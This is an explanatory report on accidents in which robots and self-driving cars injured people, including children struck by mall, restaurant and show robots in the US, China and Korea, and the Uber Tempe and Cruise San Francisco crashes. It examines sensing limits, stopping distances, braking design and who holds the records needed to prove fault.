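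Husqvarna's *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* says the company introduced an AI camera in 2026 that identifies objects and then "acts according to the type of object it is". The stated purpose is to avoid objects and keep the mowing uninterrupted. The document gives no detection rate for hands, feet or small animals, so readers cannot judge from it how well the system would protect a crawling child.

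Independent tests suggest that newer mowers are better, but do not show how much better they are with children. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by Green members of the German parliament, says that five models tested in Germany in 2025 did not reliably avoid hedgehogs, but that recent tests of new models showed substantial progress, especially in those combining cameras with laser sensors. The members were arguing for tighter rules, so they had little reason to exaggerate the progress, but the motion gives no figures.

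Results for children are even more limited. A German magazine tested eight mowers without boundary wires in March 2025, and one failed because of safety problems, according to Galaxus' *Test Report*. Consumer Reports' *3 Best Robotic Lawn Mowers of 2026, Expert-Tested and Reviewed* (2026) says its favourites have "ample safety features", which doesn't show how often those features work.

A standard hedgehog test was still in preparation when the Greens introduced their motion in May 2026. Researchers at the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research and technical experts from the magazine c't were developing a dummy for it, and a federally funded project was due to establish the basis for the test by 2027. In the motion, the Greens asked the government to require certification for sale by 2030, and to make manufacturers block mowing at night much sooner.

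Cameras also make it possible for a mower to literally mistake a person for an object. A mower that classifies images could label a child's muddy foot as a clump of leaves and drive on. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by having the mower avoid anything it can't confidently identify as grass. A false alarm then leaves a patch of lawn uncut, which matters less than a needless stop on a production line. The bump and lift sensors still have to work in case the camera misses the foot.

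## Robots in public places that struck children

Shopping centres, restaurants and museums deliberately put robots among visitors' children, who run, crouch and reach out to touch them. A family with a robot mower, by contrast, can keep its children indoors while the mower runs.

Some of these robots, such as delivery robots, drive themselves and have sensors meant to keep them from hitting anyone. If one hits a child, its sensors may have failed to detect the child. Others perform a fixed routine, such as a dance or a martial-arts sequence, after an operator presses a button, and they may have no sensors switched on that could detect a child.

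### The security robot at Stanford Shopping Center

The K5 is a wheeled security robot that is 1.5 metres tall and weighs 136 kilograms. *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) lists a video camera, thermal imaging, a laser range finder, radar and a microphone among the robot's sensors. At the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, the K5 was meant to alert the authorities to odd noises, sudden changes and known criminals.

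On 7 July 2016, a K5 security robot on patrol at a California mall collided with 16-month-old Harwin Cheng. His mother, Tiffany Teng, told the television station ABC7 that the robot hit his head, that he fell face down, and that "the robot did not stop and it kept moving forward". According to *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016), the robot ran over his right foot, which swelled but was not broken. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, Teng said she had stood in front of the robot and tried to push it back.

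The manufacturer, Knightscope (2016), gave a different account in an incident report on 13 July. It said the boy left his guardians and ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front quarter, the robot stopped, and he fell. The robot resumed its patrol once his guardians had fetched him and the path was clear. The company acknowledged a scrape on his leg and a bruise with minor swelling.

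Both sides agree that the robot and the boy touched and that he fell and was hurt, but they disagree about whether the robot moved while he was on the floor. Knightscope's evidence is that the robot registered no vibration alert and that its motors did not fault, which they would have done on meeting an obstacle. This evidence would be strong if a toddler's foot under a wheel were known to trigger either signal, but the company did not give the thresholds, and a small foot offers little resistance to such a heavy machine. If Teng is right, the sensors failed to detect the contact.

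Knightscope's report on the Stanford Mall incident presents the lack of an alert as a sign that the robot had not run over anything. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) said the company agreed that its sensors had not registered an obstacle correctly, but the company's report does not say that.

Both accounts could be partly true. The robot may have stopped on contact, and the boy may have fallen too close to its base for its sensors to detect him. It could then have set off again with his foot in front of a wheel. The driverless forklift that killed a warehouse worker in Washington State restarted in much the same way. A frightened parent might not notice a half-second stop. This explanation is a guess that could have been checked against the robot's video and motor records, which Knightscope described to reporters but does not appear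 to have published.

Knightscope also said that its robots had driven over 25,000 miles and met thousands of adults, children and pets without a reported incident. Like the chess robot's 15 years without an injury, this record proves little about their safety. If 3,000 people had passed the robots unharmed, the true injury rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. The record would also omit any injury that nobody reported. Teng said a security guard had told her that a robot hurt another child the same week, though nobody seems to have confirmed this.

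If the company is right, the robot treated the boy as an obstacle and did not allow for his sudden change of direction, whereas if Teng is right, it failed to detect him on the floor. Neither account describes an attack, or a robot that mistook a child for another object. The shopping centre docked its robots while it investigated, but does not seem to have published any findings.

### Why a robot with sensors can still hit a child

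Many mobile robots carry a laser scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane. If the plane is 20 centimetres above the floor, the scanner detects the legs of a standing child but misses a hand flat on the floor or a head leaning in higher up, towards the edge of a tray. Designers often add a depth camera, which measures the distance to objects, and mount it higher up, tilted towards the floor. The camera usually has a blind zone close to the robot's body.

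Suppose the camera is one metre above the floor and the lower edge of its view slopes down at 40 degrees. As the robot approaches something, the camera loses sight of it at

distance = (camera height − object height) ÷ tan 40°.

A toddler 80 centimetres tall stays partly in view until about 24 centimetres from the robot's camera. The same toddler lying down is only 15 centimetres high and drops out of view at about one metre. A robot can therefore track a child correctly, then lose them when they fall over in front of it. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding sensors near the floor, or by programming the robot to wait when something it has detected disappears from view.

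A robot also needs room to stop. It keeps going at full speed while its software reacts, and then slows down:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

A fairly typical delivery robot, described in a product sheet on the website of Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, is 1.15 metres tall, weighs 50 kilograms and travels at up to 4 kilometres an hour. The table compares that speed with the K5's usual patrol speed. Its figures are illustrative and use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared, and a child running straight at the robot at 2 metres a second.

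| Robot's speed | Distance the robot needs to stop | Distance the child runs in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 km/h (K5 on patrol) | 0.23 m | 1.5 m |
| 4 km/h (delivery robot) | 0.95 m | 2.8 m |

Because the two distances add up, if the child runs out from behind a chair less than about 3.8 metres from the delivery robot, they will collide before it stops, even if its sensors detect the child immediately. Stopping distance is a less likely explanation for the K5, which was moving slowly and, according to the company, had already begun to steer away.

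Harder braking would help, but a robot carrying soup can't brake very hard without spilling it. Bear Robotics' *Emergency Collision Prevention* describes a function on the company's delivery robots that tracks moving obstacles and applies emergency brakes if necessary. Tracking lets a robot react sooner to a child it can detect, but not to one hidden by a table. Braking also can't prevent a child from running into a stationary robot.

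### The delivery robot in Chaozhou

In March 2024, a delivery robot knocked down a child under four who was running around a restaurant in Chaozhou, in southern China, and cut the child's left brow. The People's Daily article *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed.

The restaurant had paid some of the medical bills and waived the cost of the meal, but the two sides could not agree on compensation. The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan, arguing that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch her child. The Xiangqiao District People's Court held that the restaurant had not produced enough evidence that it had met its duty to keep customers safe. It also found the guardian at fault for poor supervision and ordered the restaurant to bear half the loss.

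We know who had to pay, but not why the robot hit the child. Zhao and Wang don't name the model or report any finding about its sensors, its speed or whether it braked. Delivery robots normally drive themselves and have some way of avoiding obstacles, so probably nobody was steering this one, but we don't know whether its sensing was working that day. The published facts are consistent with a blind zone, a late stop or a child running into the side of the robot. They are also consistent with misperception, but there is no evidence for it.

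Under China's Civil Code, restaurants and other public venues have a duty to protect the people in them. The court could find that this restaurant had failed in that duty without the family having to prove what the robot had detected. Xie Zefen, the judge in the case, later advised businesses to put up clear warning signs, plan robots' routes sensibly, maintain the machines, train staff and point out the route to customers. Keeping a robot to an aisle where children don't play makes it less dangerous, regardless of how good its sensors are.

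A more recent accident in South Korea shows that a slow robot can do serious harm because of what it carries. On 14 November 2026, a child was standing in a restaurant aisle when a serving robot approached with hot *galbitang*, a beef-rib soup. According to iNews24's *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어* (2026), the child glanced back, then turned forward to walk on and collided with the robot. The soup spilled on the child's arm and caused second-degree burns, which the hospital said would need a year of outpatient treatment.

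This account comes from the child's parent, who took it to a television programme and is pursuing a criminal complaint. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) also describes a collision between the child and the robot. It is not publicly known whether the robot detected the child or was slowing down. The parent blamed the lack of a cover over the food and said the restaurant could have placed the food lower on the robot. Either measure would have made the burn less likely, even if the robot had still hit the child.

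### The humanoid at the Xiangyang science museum

On 12 November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten trip to the science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. The fullest account is 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). The girl's mother, Ms Wang, who had watched the museum's security video several times, said the children were standing around the robot when it came closer under a staff member's control, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. She said her daughter had not moved. The foot hit the girl's upper lip, which needed stitches, and she lost two teeth from the blow and two more during treatment.

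A museum official said that the operator "misoperated" the robot and had not judged the safe distance. The operator worked for Anda Chuangzhan, the company that ran the museum's exhibits. The official did not say whether the operator had pressed the wrong button or had meant to start the robot's kick but placed it too close. A clearer remote control might have helped prevent the first mistake, and a marked line on the floor might have helped prevent the second.

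The museum also said that the robot was in a training rehearsal, not a scheduled show. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) applies the phrase "training rehearsal" to the operator instead, which would mean that a trainee was at the controls. Neither version is much of an excuse. Ms Wang said that the kindergarten had come specifically to watch the robot, and a rehearsal is a good reason to keep children away. The family said that there was no barrier, warning line or attendant.

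A person was controlling the robot, at least enough to start the kick. None of the reports mentions a system for detecting people, whether on or off. As far as anyone has reported, nothing about the girl affected what the robot did, so it neither attacked her nor mistook her for anything.

The family asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's operating log and any investigation report, but had received none of them by late August 2026. They were seeking 150,000 yuan, and the company had offered medical costs plus 20,000 yuan, which it called humanitarian aid. A few days after the case drew national attention, the two sides settled on undisclosed terms. Yangcheng Evening News's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026) reported the settlement and cited local officials, who repeated that staff had misjudged the distance. The company confirmed that the robot was made by Unitree, a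 Chinese maker of humanoid robots, and the museum was still staging shows with Unitree robots.

### Linyi and other cases in 2026

In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a stage in a shopping mall in Linyi, eastern China. Hu (2026), in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, relays press reports that staff had put up a safety line and repeatedly asked people to keep back. Some children climbed over the line to touch the robots. One robot was partway through a martial-arts sequence, and its leg hit a boy who had crossed. Someone from the rental company said that a robot could not stop a movement in time once it had received the command.

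It is unclear whether anyone tried to stop the robot or only realised afterwards that they could not have. Stopping a humanoid in the middle of a kick is also physically difficult because it is standing on one foot. Unlike a factory arm, which can lock its joints and stay where it is, it may topple onto someone nearby if it freezes or loses power. To stop safely, it has to put its foot down first, and by then it may already have hit a child within reach of its leg.

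The boy broke the venue's rules, as did the boy at the Moscow chess tournament, but a child stepping over a rope to touch a robot is foreseeable misuse. The Linyi venue had more protection than the other venues for which details are available.

| Place and date | What directed the robot | Separation from the audience | Who was hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | An operator, who started a kick | None, according to the family | Girl aged five, four teeth lost |
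| Chengdu, February 2026 | A preset path, which the robot left | No physical barrier | Older person in the front row, knocked over and bruised |
| Linyi, March 2026 | A martial-arts routine | A safety line and verbal warnings | Boy who had crossed the line |
| Urumqi, reported June 2026 | A martial-arts routine | No rigid barrier | Boy, kicked in the stomach |
| Wuhan, June 2026 | Another child, according to the family | No fence | Girl aged two, forehead injured |

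None of the reports says that any of these robots had person detection turned on. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that local media identified the robot in Urumqi as Unitree's G1. The G1 has a LiDAR and a depth camera, but these can keep it from kicking someone only if the program that performs the kick uses them. Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons and compares this with the impact of a 10-kilogram object, but 100 newtons is roughly what such an object weighs at rest. The harm from a kick also depends on the speed and mass of the leg. The boy was reportedly not badly hurt. Lim also mentions a G1 that injured a child with its arm during a dance in Shanxi province in March.

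The family of the girl in Wuhan said she had crouched down to play with the robot dog when it suddenly ran into her. The shop said it normally warned children to keep back and had staff beside them when they operated the robots, but it did not know exactly what had happened this time. It planned to add a fence.

Unlike the other robots, the one in Chengdu did not do what its operators had planned. 中国新闻周刊 reports that it suddenly left its preset path and moved towards the crowd, but gives no cause. A positioning error, a slip or a stray command could have caused this. If the robot's program used sensors to follow the path, a sensing error might have contributed, whereas it could not contribute to a kick that runs the same way regardless of who is there.

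At a Shenzhen trade fair in November 2016, a staff member pressed a robot's forward button instead of reverse, and the robot hit a glass panel, which broke and cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer told reporters that somebody had opened the robot's face mask, which switched off its obstacle sensors. That explanation does not account for why the robot could still drive with those sensors off.

The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, has a summary labelled as AI-generated. According to the summary, a customer pushed a humanoid robot, which responded with kicks and punches until staff restrained it. The summary gives no evidence that the robot was aiming at the customer, and the entry mentions that a person may have been controlling it remotely. Even without an operator, a humanoid may step and swing its arms to regain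 its balance after a push, which could look like fighting back on video.

### Proving the cause when the company holds the records

Zhao and Wang point out that a parent's video of a robot hitting a child will not show whether the robot failed to detect the child, received a wrong command, or was working in conditions it was not designed for. The records that could show this are usually in the robot or on a company's servers. In Xiangyang, a command log would show which button the operator pressed and when. In Chaozhou, the useful records would be the robot's speed and the obstacles it had registered in the seconds before the collision.

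Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Zhao and Wang that injured people have trouble proving the cause and who was at fault because companies hold the operating logs and the core technical data. Luo Sikai, a lawyer in Fujian, compared this with road accidents in an interview with Hu. Traffic police in China issue a formal finding that divides up responsibility for a car crash, but there is often no neutral body to do this after a robot accident, and the victim has to sue. Luo added that manufacturers may not want to share their data with insurers either.

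The lack of records matters most for claims against the manufacturer, which in Luo's view owes nothing unless there is evidence of a defect. A family can more easily sue the venue for failing to protect them, as in Chaozhou, or sue the operator's employer. A robot's design may therefore go unexamined even if it contributed to the accident.

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court issued an opinion on how judges should handle disputes involving AI. According to the Supreme People's Court's announcement, it has 24 articles and applies existing law, since China has no dedicated AI law. Three of them bear on robot injuries:

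- Article 3 makes fault the default test. The injured person generally has to show that someone was careless, unless a law provides otherwise.
- Article 9 says that producers and sellers are liable under product law when a defect in an AI product causes harm.
- Article 17 lets people ask the court to collect evidence that they cannot obtain themselves for objective reasons. The court can also do so on its own initiative when necessary.

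In the commentary *规则转译*, law professor Sun (2026) explains that judges looking for a defect should weigh the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn, and how much control the user had. If a robot kicks because someone pressed a button, the user's control probably makes it harder to blame the manufacturer. The robot's design should matter more if it chooses its own route through a restaurant, because the user has less control.

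Article 17 could have helped the Xiangyang family if they had gone to court. But it doesn't guarantee that a log exists, that nobody has overwritten it, or that a judge can interpret it without the manufacturer's help. The opinion goes further for copyright. *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu, 2026) reports that Li Jian, a judge at the court, said developers who deny infringement must produce evidence about their training data and how their models work, because nobody else can get it. The same reasoning applies to a robot's logs, but Li was discussing only copyright cases. Zheng suggested that China could explore adjusting the burden of proof in technical cases where companies hold most of the evidence.

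The argument against such a change is that a small exhibition company may have no more access to the manufacturer's data than the victim does, and would lose for not producing records it never had. One answer is to put the duty on whoever can retrieve the log. Another is to require robots in public places to keep a short record of commands, detections and motor forces, and to preserve it after a collision. Self-driving cars already record such data, and investigators have published some of it.

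Since 1 May 2026, a city regulation in Hangzhou, a centre of China's robot industry, has encouraged companies to give each robot a code and to record its production, sale, maintenance and disposal. These records would help an investigator find out who had serviced a robot, but not what the robot detected before it hit someone.

### Proposed rules for robot shows

Operators need little training to put on a show. An amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that beginners learn the remote control very easily, and that operators don't know what counts as compliant because there is no common standard. A former rental operator told Hu that a quick learner needs an hour or two. He wanted robot operators to be licensed, as drone pilots are.

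Zhou Di, a senior engineer who serves on a pool of experts for China's science ministry, warned Hu against relying on robots to recognise danger in a crowd. Children run about unpredictably, people block the sensors, and avoidance may not work reliably when everything is moving. He said mature safety measures exist, but that many shows leave the robot's force and range of movement unreduced for the sake of the spectacle. He proposed:

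- rigid barriers and a set viewing distance for kicks, arm swings and other forceful movements;
- compulsory limits on force and range of movement;
- an emergency stop within easy reach;
- safety training for operators.

Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, wants accidents to be reported and humanoids to pass a safety assessment before they enter malls, schools or care homes. None of these individual proposals is yet a national rule for performances. National standards for general robot safety are already in force, and in August 2026 the industry ministry asked for comments on a plan for humanoid standards.

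Beijing's economic development zone has begun a pilot scheme for commercial robot shows. According to Hu, it requires a safety officer at the show and an electronic fence that keeps the robot inside a fixed performance area. The fence might have prevented the accident in Chengdu if the robot could still track its position, but it would not have helped the boy in Linyi, who walked into the robot's area.

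A physical barrier keeps the robot and the audience apart, but it has to be far enough from the robot. For example, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall that takes two unplanned steps of 30 centimetres and then falls flat towards the audience could reach 1.9 metres from where it started. A child's arm stretched over the rail could take up another half a metre, so the barrier should be at least 2.4 metres from the robot's starting point. In Xiangyang, the robot took two steps towards children who were already standing around it.

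## Two self-driving cars whose records were published

For most of the machines in these cases, nobody outside the companies knows what the sensors registered. Two self-driving car crashes are exceptions. In 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Investigators later published what each car's software had computed about the woman, with times given in places to a hundredth of a second. These records show whether the software mistook her for something else, and whether that mistake was why the car hurt her.

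The Tempe record comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The report relies on data from Uber. Investigators compared these with data from the car's built-in Volvo recorders, and the two sets matched on how the car moved. Only Uber's data show how the software labelled what it detected.

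The San Francisco record is less independent. It is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote its technical appendix. Cruise hired both. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent states that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of the data Cruise gave it, and the published appendix has many redactions.

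### What the software computed in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was approaching at about 45 mph. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The system dealt with other road users in roughly four steps:

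1. Radar, lidar and cameras detected an object, and the software labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. The label determined the object's likely goal. The software generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.
3. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning the places where it had detected the object before, to predict a path.
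4. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car changed its speed or steered around the object.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and began step 3 again, as if the object had just appeared. This happened repeatedly in the 5.6 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
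| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

None of these predictions had her crossing in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact, though her path was simple. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median. Judging by the lane widths, she walked roughly another 9 metres before the car hit her, which works out at 1.6 metres a second. A program that kept two of her positions, half a second apart, could have measured this speed and projected her path into the car's lane.

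After each relabelling, Uber's software had only one position for her, which gives neither speed nor direction, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to supply a second position, the software instead wrongly predicted that she would travel along the road, because it assumed her goal was to keep to the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would.

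The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It could still have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross, if the label had lasted. Uber's failure to account for such crossings is hard to excuse, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

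Of these cases, the Tempe crash comes closest to a machine literally mistaking a person for an object, but that description explains little about why the car hit Herzberg. The sensors detected her from 5.6 seconds before impact, and a car should also avoid hitting vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects. The wrong labels did harm because the system lost the record of her movement when the label changed, and because some labels led it to predict that she would follow the lane.

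For example, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software had just relabelled her as "other", so it treated her as a stationary object partly blocking the lane. It planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. Three-tenths of a second later, it placed her fully in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer past.

### How long braking would have been enough

The recorded speeds make it possible to calculate when the car could still have stopped. As with the delivery robot, braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. The figures here exclude reaction time.

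At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres a second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that limit, the car needed 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, to stop, but it covered only about 22 metres before impact.

Uber also limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the brakes would take 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, while the car travelled about 25 metres. This raises the total stopping distance to around 40 metres.

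| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Needed if full braking began at once | Needed with Uber's gradual build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 74 m | 29 m | 42 m |
| 2.6 | 50 m | 28 m | 42 m |
| 1.5 | 28 m | 27 m | 41 m |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 27 m | 40 m |

The first distance comes from the NTSB, and the others are estimates from the recorded speeds. They show that the car could have stopped within Uber's limits if it had started braking when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, or up to about 0.4 seconds later. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it could have stopped only if its deceleration had reached 7 metres per second squared instantly, which real brakes cannot do.

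The car could brake harder than Uber allowed. Police tests found that it could decelerate at an average of 9 metres per second squared on that road. In theory, braking at that rate from 1.2 seconds away would have stopped it in about 21 metres, just short of Herzberg. In practice, the brakes would have taken a moment to respond, and the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

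### A one-second delay to avoid false alarms

When the software computed that the car would hit Herzberg, it did not brake. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed, which the system was designed to treat as an emergency. In an emergency, it first suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over.

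Uber told investigators that it had added this "action suppression" because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. The concern was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these. Like raising a detection threshold, delaying the car's response reduces needless stops but increases the danger to real people.

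The car's programmed response after the delay is harder to defend. If maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the car would apply it. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and begin to slow gradually, but would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the gradual slowdown may not have begun. The car had lost a little speed beforehand only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

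Removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference. If the car had started braking when the software recognised the emergency, but with the gradual build-up that Uber required, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, only slightly below the actual speed. If Uber had also let the brakes go straight to 7 metres per second squared, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph.

By December 2018, Uber had abolished the delay before braking, quadrupled the rate at which braking could build up, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms that led to hard braking. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result is weak evidence of how the cars would perform on roads like Mill Avenue.

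### The disabled brakes and the distracted operator

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and was the nearest thing in the car to separate protective sensing. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands.

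Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, tested the same model of car on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

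Within nine months of the crash, Uber had resolved the technical conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

The NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*, on the car's equipment, says the close-range cameras and ultrasonic sensors were not in use either. They would hardly have helped, since they covered only the nearest five metres, which the car crossed in about a quarter of a second.

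With the factory braking off, the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up again about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The dashboard video shows Herzberg only in the last two seconds, but darkness was little excuse for not seeing her sooner. When police repeated the scene at night, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

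Uber's design made the operator's task harder than necessary. The car gave no alert when it began suppressing its brakes, so even an attentive operator would not have known that the software had detected an emergency and that she had to respond. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. Its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year, so it had reason to expect this kind of distraction.

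Uber's simulation suggests that better software would have prevented the crash without help from the operator or Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The revised system kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, it identified Herzberg from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because the simulation tested the software on the crash that Uber's engineers had studied most closely, it is better evidence that they had found the faults than that the new software was reliable.

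### How the Cruise car lost track of a pedestrian

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman began crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the right-hand lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan hit her there at about 22 mph, and its driver fled. The impact threw her back into the right-hand lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside.

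The Cruise car had labelled her correctly until then. Its software had been tracking her as a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. It had predicted that she would leave the Cruise car's lane before the car arrived, and she did. About two seconds before the Nissan reached her, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other or where she might land if they did.

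After the Nissan hit her, she no longer looked or moved like someone walking. She went over its bonnet and onto its roof, and within a second the Cruise car was tracking her only intermittently. She landed about 6.5 metres ahead of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. It last correctly labelled her a "pedestrian" 0.3 seconds before it hit her.

The car braked because its sensors had detected something in the space ahead. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that the software presumed an unidentified obstacle might be a person. This was a better rule than Uber's, which treated unknown objects as stationary and largely ignored them unless they were in the way. But the braking command came only 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

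Exponent and Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagree about whether the car should have avoided her. Exponent argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. Koopman replied that a computer should do better. Exponent itself calculated that a braking command at the moment she landed would have prevented the contact. The car sent the command about half a second later, after travelling about another 4 metres.

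Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, when the Cruise car was more than 20 metres away and could have stopped in about 5 metres by braking hard. The redacted passages may contain an explanation.

Koopman also criticizes the car's earlier acceleration, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, while the woman was walking across its lane. The car sped up because it predicted that she would be out of the lane before it got there. California law requires drivers to reduce speed or otherwise take care when someone is in a crosswalk. Slowing down then would also have left the car more room when the Nissan threw her back.

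### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After hitting her, the car should have stopped and stayed where it was. Cruise had programmed different responses for different collisions, and the software chose between them in roughly this way:

1. Sensors registered contact with the outside of the car.
2. The software looked up where it had been tracking nearby objects just before the contact, to work out which side of the car had been hit.
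3. It estimated how serious the collision was, partly from the side of impact and the type of object.
4. For a more serious collision it ordered an emergency stop. For a less serious one it ordered the car to pull over into the outermost lane, so as not to block traffic.

The error arose in step 2. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar sensors this system relied on. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software's last estimate of her position therefore wrongly placed her beside the car. It classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

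The car's movement also depended on a second error, in its map. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have met the requirement by staying put, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software did not accept it as a suitable place to stop. Without the map error, the car might have stayed still even though it had misread the collision.

The car's front left wheel ran over the woman, and she was underneath the car when it stopped. It stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her along the road.

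When choosing how to respond to a collision, the car's software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, so an unknown object counted the same as a person. According to Exponent, the loss of the pedestrian label was therefore not the problem. The car would have made the same choice if it had still labelled her as a pedestrian but had her position wrong.

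### What the car registered while dragging her

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the wide-angle camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, and she was not on the list of objects that the driving software worked from.

The car's anti-lock brakes also reacted when the wheel ran over her. About two seconds after the car moved off again, its traction control registered resistance from her body. The software did not connect these signals with the pedestrian who had disappeared from in front of the car a few seconds before.

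A monitor designed to catch mechanical faults brought the car to rest 8.8 seconds after the first impact. Her legs had obstructed one rear wheel, so it had not turned by the same amount as the others, which the software treated as a sign that the car was no longer driving properly. The stop did not depend on detecting a person, and without the obstruction the car might have kept going. Koopman notes that it could have dragged her for up to 100 feet if it had not stopped.

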